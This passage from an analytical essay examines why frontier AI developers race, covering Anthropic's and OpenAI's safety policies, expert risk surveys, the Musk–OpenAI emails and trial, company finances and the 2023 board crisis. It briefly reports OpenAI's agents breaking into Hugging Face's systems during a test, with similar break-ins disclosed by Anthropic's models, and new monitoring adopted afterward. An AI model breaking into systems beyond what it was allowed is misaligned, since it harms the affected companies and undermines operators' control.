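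Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't attach the escape clause's conditions to that judgment, so a careless rival could in principle lead OpenAI to lower its standard without announcing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not saying how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" to begin with. A commitment that loose would give OpenAI less need for the escape clause.

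### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's pledge was firmer. The company originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy set capability levels and the protections each required to keep risk acceptable.

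Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. An appendix, which mainly concerns "highly capable" models, sets out when rivals' behavior would commit Anthropic to a delay. Anthropic defines these models for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

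| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
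| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row, which does not appear in the appendix, covers the case that the other three leave out, and it is the situation most people have in mind when they talk about an AI race. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead also ends once it loses its lead. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be only as safe as its margin allows.

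Anthropic says it gave up the pledge because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz warned that expecting ruthless competition can produce it, and Anthropic's decision comes close to an example because it was based on what the company expected rivals to do.

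The policy also contains reasons for the change that are unrelated to rivals. Anthropic found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid, and it no longer thought it could describe the necessary tests in detail in advance. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its notes on successive versions that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an old threshold for automating AI research, which made the old rules harder to apply.

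People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by changing its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, argues that the old policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The writer admits that readers could easily have got another impression, and that Anthropic was responsible for it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that the old text read as unconditional, which makes the switch to a conditional promise "massive". Both can be right, because a company that may rewrite its own rules is never completely bound by them, but the embarrassment of publicly abandoning a clear rule gives the rule some force. Version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, makes explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, which took effect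 in July, still had the appendix on competitors.

The new policy shows which precautions Anthropic thinks it can take alone. The company expects to meet the standard it sets out for the whole industry on models that could help amateurs make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it does not guarantee any level of safety by itself. The industry standard for these models includes protection against theft by attackers backed by leading states, while Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security. It also points out that developers in a credible common regime would not need to guard their models against one another, so cooperation would make this protection easier.

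Anthropic's policy matches the trap explanation most closely of all the cases, at least on paper. The company expects to lose standing if it pauses alone, and it promises to be careful if its rivals are and to go slower if it has no close rival. In stag hunt terms, it describes itself as a hunter who will go after the stag once the others do. The policy shows what Anthropic says it would do, but the situations that would test it may never arise.

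### How experts rate the pressure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

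One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to develop AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with two others for the highest average score. The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and organizations take practical, cost-effective measures against it.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
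|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Power centralization** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Experts estimated that practical measures would remove more than half the chance of catastrophe from competition, and about two-fifths of the chance from each of the other three risks. They may therefore think competition responds unusually well to policy, although each had to imagine what the measures would be. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent around the first estimate for competition. Experts on a risk may also worry about it more than other people do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most popular choices.

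The ratings concern how much harm competition might do, and they don't show whether a company that cut a precaution had any choice. Saeri and colleagues call the neglect of safety a collective-action problem, but the study didn't measure what a developer would lose by slowing down. For nearly all the risks, experts also gave developers of general-purpose AI high responsibility. The definition of responsibility included the ability to address the risk, so the experts evidently think developers can do something about these risks.

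### Necessity or excuse?

A company that weakens a safety promise has reason to cite its rivals, whatever its motive. A founder who wants to be first, or a board that wants more revenue, can say the change was unavoidable, and outsiders can't easily check what would have happened if the company had kept its promise. Judging whether competition forced the change takes evidence beyond the company's own explanation.

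The best evidence would be internal estimates, made before the decision, of how many customers or researchers a three-month delay would lose, and to which rivals. Such estimates would at least show that managers' fear of rivals was sincere. If managers first mentioned rivals in the press release, it would look more like an excuse. Anthropic's new policy requires something similar. If the company decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other models already pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If that argument plays a major part, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. But Anthropic writes the comparison itself and may redact it. It guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

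Which precautions a company drops can also help show whether competition was the reason. Competition can explain the loss of a safeguard that takes months or a lot of computing power, but not a decision to stop letting employees report violations anonymously, which takes very little of either. Version 3.0 kept that protection, along with a ban on contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns. A company that gave up only what competition had made hard to keep would be expected to do this, but so would a company using competition as an excuse, because these promises are easy to keep.

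Reversals would be stronger evidence of a company's motives. A company that loosened a rule only because of its rivals should tighten it again when they improve, whereas one that used them as an excuse would find another reason not to. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if they all adopt strong protections, so outsiders could check whether it does. OpenAI's clause would also produce evidence, since the company must announce any use of it and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than its rivals'.

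### Developers that held back

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a precaution does not always make a company fall behind. Within months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic restricted the model's release and kept it from the general public because, in Tewari's account, it could find and exploit unrepaired flaws in operating systems. The company did not obviously suffer for it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, and at about $1.3 trillion some time later.

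Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview counts against the claim that any restraint is ruinous, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had other models to sell, and nobody knows how much more the company would have been worth if it had sold this one to everybody. Limiting who can use a finished model also doesn't stop its developer from building the next one, or from using the finished model to help. If Mythos Preview was well ahead of its competitors, the trap explanation predicts this behavior, because a leader can wait without falling behind. A fairer test would be a company that held back a model while a rival was selling one just as good.

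OpenAI adopted new monitoring in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power. If monitored work needs a fifth more computing power than before, the same computers can do about 17 per cent less of it. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September.

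The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach was not the only reason for these changes, and that it was tightening its standards as its models became more capable. But the breach must have made carelessness riskier for OpenAI, because customers and governments were watching. Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, so OpenAI's closest competitor was under scrutiny too. A company does not fall behind by taking a precaution that its rivals also have reason to take.

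Anthropic has also kept a promise early. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. The company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it can also advertise better safeguards to customers.

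Precautions can even give a company an advantage. In an essay of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Almost every time, he writes, those companies soon took more interest in the practice. When skilled researchers are scarce, a safeguard that attracts them can benefit a company overall and spread to its rivals. This works only for practices that recruits know and care about.

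Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its September 2026 pause in *People must remain in control of the future*, which attributes the pause to safety and security work and describes "a real competitive cost" without giving a figure. Both companies were calling for common rules when they made these claims, and the case for such rules is stronger if caution hurts a company commercially.

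## Ambition and belief as causes of racing

A lawsuit has made public many of the private messages OpenAI's founders wrote while deciding what to do. Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore did not establish anyone's motives, but the emails and testimony contain a good deal about them.

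Leaders might race because they want power, wealth or a place in history. They might think AI will do so much good that delaying it would lead to deaths. Or they might think that someone will build it regardless, so the most careful people should build it first. This last belief is the hardest to tell apart from a trap, because it is about rivals.

### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation", according to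 the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

Taken at face value, Altman's email shows that he wanted to build AI because Google would otherwise build it first. But he was pitching the project to a rich man who distrusted Google, and someone who simply wanted to build AI could have written the same email. A month later, Altman suggested delaying a letter about regulation until the new project was under way. Someone who mainly wanted to slow AI down would have sent the letter at once, unless he thought it would carry more weight coming from the head of a laboratory.

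Altman's testimony makes his motive harder to determine. He told the court that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). If he mainly wanted to keep Google from controlling AI alone, its lead made a competitor more necessary. A large lead is more likely to discourage someone who wants to win, though it could also discourage anyone who thinks the attempt is hopeless.

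Musk connected OpenAI's pace to a rival more directly. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He told his colleagues to give OpenAI a sense of urgency and to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show potential recruits that OpenAI was serious. DeepMind was competing for the same people. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer, and he asked Musk whether he could raise all their salaries by $100,000 to $200,000.

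Without DeepMind, Musk would probably have gone slower, at least in hiring. By January 2018, however, he was complaining that everyone except Google would soon be "consigned to irrelevance". This is different from fearing a disaster, because a founder can be irrelevant even if Google's AI works perfectly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the fear of irrelevance would count as enmity, which makes a team take more risks to avoid losing.

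The record is less clear for Sutskever and Brockman. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He measured OpenAI against Google throughout, but he was also excited by the research and thought AGI might be only a few years away, so he might have wanted the chips just as soon if Google had not existed.

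Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he described plans to expand OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build custom chips and a massive data center.

That April Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is the closest thing in the emails to a promise to slow down. But it applied only to careful rivals, so it is more consistent with the belief that the most careful developer should build AGI first than with a commercial trap. It also left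 OpenAI to judge which rivals were careful enough.

### Who would control AGI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a company that could raise more money, and fell out over who would run it. Altman testified that Musk at one point asked for 90 per cent of the shares and always insisted on a controlling stake, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). When his co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said control might pass to his children.

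Musk's own email from that September is milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Sutskever told the court that Musk wanted control because he thought his other businesses had suffered when he gave some of it up. This motive is more ordinary than wanting to rule the world, but it might have led to the same result.

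On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman emailed their doubts to Musk and Altman. They told Musk he had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They wrote that all of them feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman told the court that he was also thinking of running for governor of California at the time. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from objecting sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

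Brockman also wrote about money in his journal, asking himself in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the trial, his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of picking snippets from the journal that read very differently in context. Still, Brockman is unlikely to have been posing for the public in a private journal. But people can want both a fortune and safe AI, and his wish to be rich doesn't show how fast he would have gone without a rival.

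Most of the evidence about power also fails to show whether ambition or a trap caused the racing. It shows that the founders cared a great deal about who would control AGI, but as long as rivals are close, founders with this ambition would outwardly act the same way as founders caught in a trap.

Little of the testimony concerns precautions. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. If she was right, Altman misled a colleague about a safety check, but her answer doesn't show whether he was trying to beat a rival or just thought the check unnecessary. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf,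 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough", but this was an opposing lawyer's claim, not a witness's testimony.

The quarrel helps explain why there are so many competitors, which the trap explanation takes for granted. OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms because he demanded unilateral control. He left, built up AI research at his car company, Tesla, and later founded a direct competitor. If the founders had trusted one another, there might have been one fewer company in the race.

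### Two more competitors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety at the center of their work. Anthropic has since described its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Altman made the same argument in 2015 for trying to beat other companies to powerful AI, and Anthropic's version adds OpenAI to those companies.

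Some evidence suggests that Anthropic would have gone slower without a rival. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), the company says that it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only after the best publicly available models had come closer to it in capability, by which time ChatGPT had appeared. But Anthropic was then a small company with no experience of selling anything, so it may have had other reasons to wait. It also kept training larger models while it waited.

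Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He could have been sincere about both if he thought he was in a trap. When he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. But xAI was new when he signed the letter, so it had no system advanced enough for the letter to cover and could have used the six months to catch up.

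At the trial Musk gave a more personal account of why he had helped found OpenAI. He said he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. By Musk's account, Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that this was why OpenAI exists, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Only Musk's side of the conversation is in evidence, but if he remembers it correctly, he had reason to think Google would not hold back.

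Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterpoint to Google. That is a reasonable case for a second developer when the first has no serious competition, but a weaker one for xAI, because by 2023 Google was already competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Musk would have to argue that none of them could be trusted either, and anyone founding a sixth or seventh company could argue the same. The judge found it "ironic" that Musk was building AI himself when his lawyers wanted to present evidence that it might cause human extinction.

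In July 2026 Musk conceded that the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each extra team usually makes a disaster more likely. A founder who joins the race to make it safer therefore succeeds only if his own caution, or his influence on the other teams, outweighs the haste his arrival causes.

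### The cost of delay

Leaders who believe that AI will save lives have a reason to hurry even without competitors. In "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023), Altman wrote that the benefits would be so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Neither essay argues for going as fast as possible.

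Effective accelerationism is a movement that began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its followers want technology and markets to advance without restraint, and regard this as a continuation of life's tendency to capture and use more energy. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cost lives, and compared the preventable deaths to murder. Accelerationists want competition to run its course, unlike Scott Alexander, who wanted a "gardener" to suppress it. They don't think that racing sacrifices anything important, so they could race without being in a multipolar trap.

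Whether delaying AI would increase deaths overall depends on how much the delay improves safety. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save just as many lives on average. Someone who expects great benefits from AI should still prefer to wait if a year of safety research would reduce the risk by more than that.

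The calculation is different for someone who mainly wants to be present when advanced AI arrives. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that a short delay makes little difference to posterity but could mean that people alive today die just before AI would have given them very long lives. She also mentions the appeal of the work itself, since it is fascinating to figure out how minds work well enough to build one. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it. A treaty among his rivals would not remove that wish, though a remark at a product launch is weak evidence that it motivates him.

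The evidence is even thinner for the other leaders. Andreessen funds AI companies and Verdon founded a chip start-up, but neither runs a frontier developer. Amodei, who has written the most about the benefits of AI, called in 2026 for the leading companies to slow down.

### Is AI inevitable?

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes the belief that someone will build dangerous AI whatever anyone does. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing half a million people a year worldwide. Other technologies advanced slowly even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into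 a drug until 1939. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than they think.

These examples are evidence against the idea that every profitable technology arrives on schedule. They are weaker evidence when a few well-funded companies are already racing to build the same technology and each expects the winner to gain an enormous advantage.

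Grace also questions whether believing in such a race is a good reason to join it. In one of her games, each of two players has ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build AI. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is also a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything. These are the average payoffs, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
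| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is a trust dilemma. With these numbers, A should build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B will. Altman thought it almost certain that someone would build AI, a probability far above that threshold.

But the threshold is so low only because A loses ten units if B wins, as much as it would lose in a disaster. If A lost only five units when B won, the threshold would be two in five. If it lost nothing, A would do better to hold back even if it were certain that B would build. The belief that someone will build AI anyway therefore justifies racing only if it comes with the belief that the rival's success would itself be terrible. Musk believed this of DeepMind when he accused it of a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

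A developer who thinks he is more careful than his rivals could reply that his joining the race makes a disaster less likely. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of what one side learns about safety also helps the other. In one example, side A faces an opponent that puts everything into speed and is slightly more likely than A to misuse its victory. If A puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to zero. This is still A's best choice, because its research gives the opponent's AI half of the maximum possible safety, which is worth more than the chance of winning. Grace calls the models flawed and says that other plausible numbers give other answers. She argues that being more careful than a rival doesn't automatically make it right to race him. She adds that if nobody knows how to control such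 a machine, the good intentions of the person who switches it on hardly matter.

The journalist Karen Hao makes a related criticism in "Empire of AI" (2025), a history of OpenAI. She argues that the company's leaders chose to pursue AI by building ever larger models with ever more data and computing power, then presented this path as inevitable. She likens AI companies to empires, which claimed that they were civilizing the world and had to expand before a worse empire did. Altman's remark about Google and Musk's about DeepMind fit this pattern.

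The emails only partly support Hao's account of OpenAI's approach. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computer cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of chips. He credited many groups with this advance. OpenAI chose to bet heavily on it, but another laboratory could have done so instead.

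### The trap seen from inside

A defender of the trap explanation can accept nearly all of this evidence. The belief that someone else will build AI is like the stag hunter's fear that his partner will desert him. Altman's May 2015 email is what a person in a trust dilemma would write. If he was right about Google, competition explains why he joined the race, and his belief is only how competition affected him.

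If he was wrong, acting on the belief could still have made it true. OpenAI gave Google a competitor, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later came to distrust OpenAI. Each new company was further evidence that AI was coming regardless.

But people who want to build AI also have a motive to believe that nobody can stop it. If that belief is more than an excuse, it should change when the evidence does, and those who hold it should want to find out whether it is true. Altman took one line to dismiss the possibility of stopping. Musk had at least argued with Page, but the published emails contain no proposal to ask Google whether it would slow down if others did.

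Grace guesses that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories of the danger would slow AI down considerably. The founding of OpenAI does not fit this guess well, because its founders' fear of AI led them to start a laboratory. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to human existence, and Musk told the jury that AI "could also kill us all". To hold back, they would also have needed to believe that others would hold back.

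Competition may also select for people whose beliefs favor building AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous but inevitable might start a company to build it, while someone who thinks it is too dangerous to build, and that the world can do without it, would not. Some of this sorting would happen without any rivals, since even a single laboratory would attract people who wanted to work there. Rivals add to it when keeping up takes so much money and so many skilled people that only those willing to promise rapid progress can get them. In his email of January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. Musk wrote that December that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions every year, starting immediately, "or forget it". Three months later OpenAI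 announced a new company that could take investors' money.

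## Investors and the need for revenue

Musk's estimate that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year soon looked low. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* takes these figures from documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. Investors cover such losses because they expect to profit later. If they insist on fast growth, a developer might hurry to satisfy them even with no rival close behind.

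### What the two companies earn and owe

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts. Anthropic gave US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It added third-quarter results on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI had also filed a draft by June, according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026), but it has since put off its listing, probably until 2027. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks.

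| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue, July to September 2026** | About $10 billion (leaked documents) | $16.96 billion (filing) |
| **Operating loss, same months** | $10.9 billion, leaving out $2.6 billion of pay in shares (leaks) | $567 million (filing) |
| **Latest money raised** | $15 billion (unnamed sources) | $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private sale (completed sale) |
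| **Valuation, November 2026** | $1.25 trillion (unnamed sources) | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about $2 trillion at the first trade (market prices) |
| **Spending commitments** | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (Altman, November 2025) | $895.4 billion (filing) |

Most of the Anthropic figures appear in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The valuations include shares promised to staff; without those shares, the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. For OpenAI's latest round, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. OpenAI declined to comment when Bloomberg reported the first $11 billion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

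Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of this was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that holders can exchange for shares rose in value along with the company.

### How money can hurry a developer

A developer pays for chips and researchers long before a new model earns anything. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and had revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors had to cover the difference. But by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion of outside money in five years. OpenAI depends more on its backers. The $15 billion it raised in November would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate, although it had also raised $122 billion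 in March.

High valuations create a second kind of pressure. OpenAI is valued at about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic's offer price was about 22 times. Investors who pay such prices expect sales to multiply, and if growth slows, the company will have to sell its next shares for less. In October 2026, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's worth from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth that summer partly on models that compared poorly with its rivals'. If he is right, pressure from investors is hard to separate from competition, because growth depends on having the better model.

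Employees have a stake too, since AI companies pay them partly in shares. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, until about May 2027, to sell the rest. A researcher who recommends delaying a model before then may lower the value of her own and her colleagues' savings.

A company can disappoint its shareholders more easily than it can get out of its contracts for computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. It will also pay Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The SpaceXAI contract alone would cost $9.3 billion during a three-month delay. Many of Anthropic's customers, however,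 can stop paying at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also warns that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements, according to Mills' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

These contracts fix what Anthropic pays, but not what it does with the computers. It could use them to run its existing models for customers, or to test a new one for longer. It would have to release a new model only if customers were about to leave for a better product.

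Mills expects a public listing to add to the pressure, because shareholders will want models that beat the competition. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's rules give him some room to keep this promise. On most matters, the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

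### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, but this formal control did not protect the board in 2023. The company had also told investors to think of their money almost as a donation. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

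Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to remove Altman.

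Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The share sale later went ahead, and Microsoft got a non-voting seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024.

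The staff had other reasons to rebel. The directors had explained very little, many employees trusted Altman, and refusing to sign when nearly everyone else had signed would have been awkward. No published figures show whether the people with the most shares to sell signed first. Microsoft's offer probably mattered as much as the share sale, because it strengthened the staff's threat by letting them leave together and continue the same work.

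According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The crisis shows that employees backed by a rich partner could overrule a board that had the legal right to fire him. The employees might have been more willing to accept a delay if the board had explained it and left Altman in charge.

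### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limits belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn this company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It said that it needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large amounts wanted "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares.

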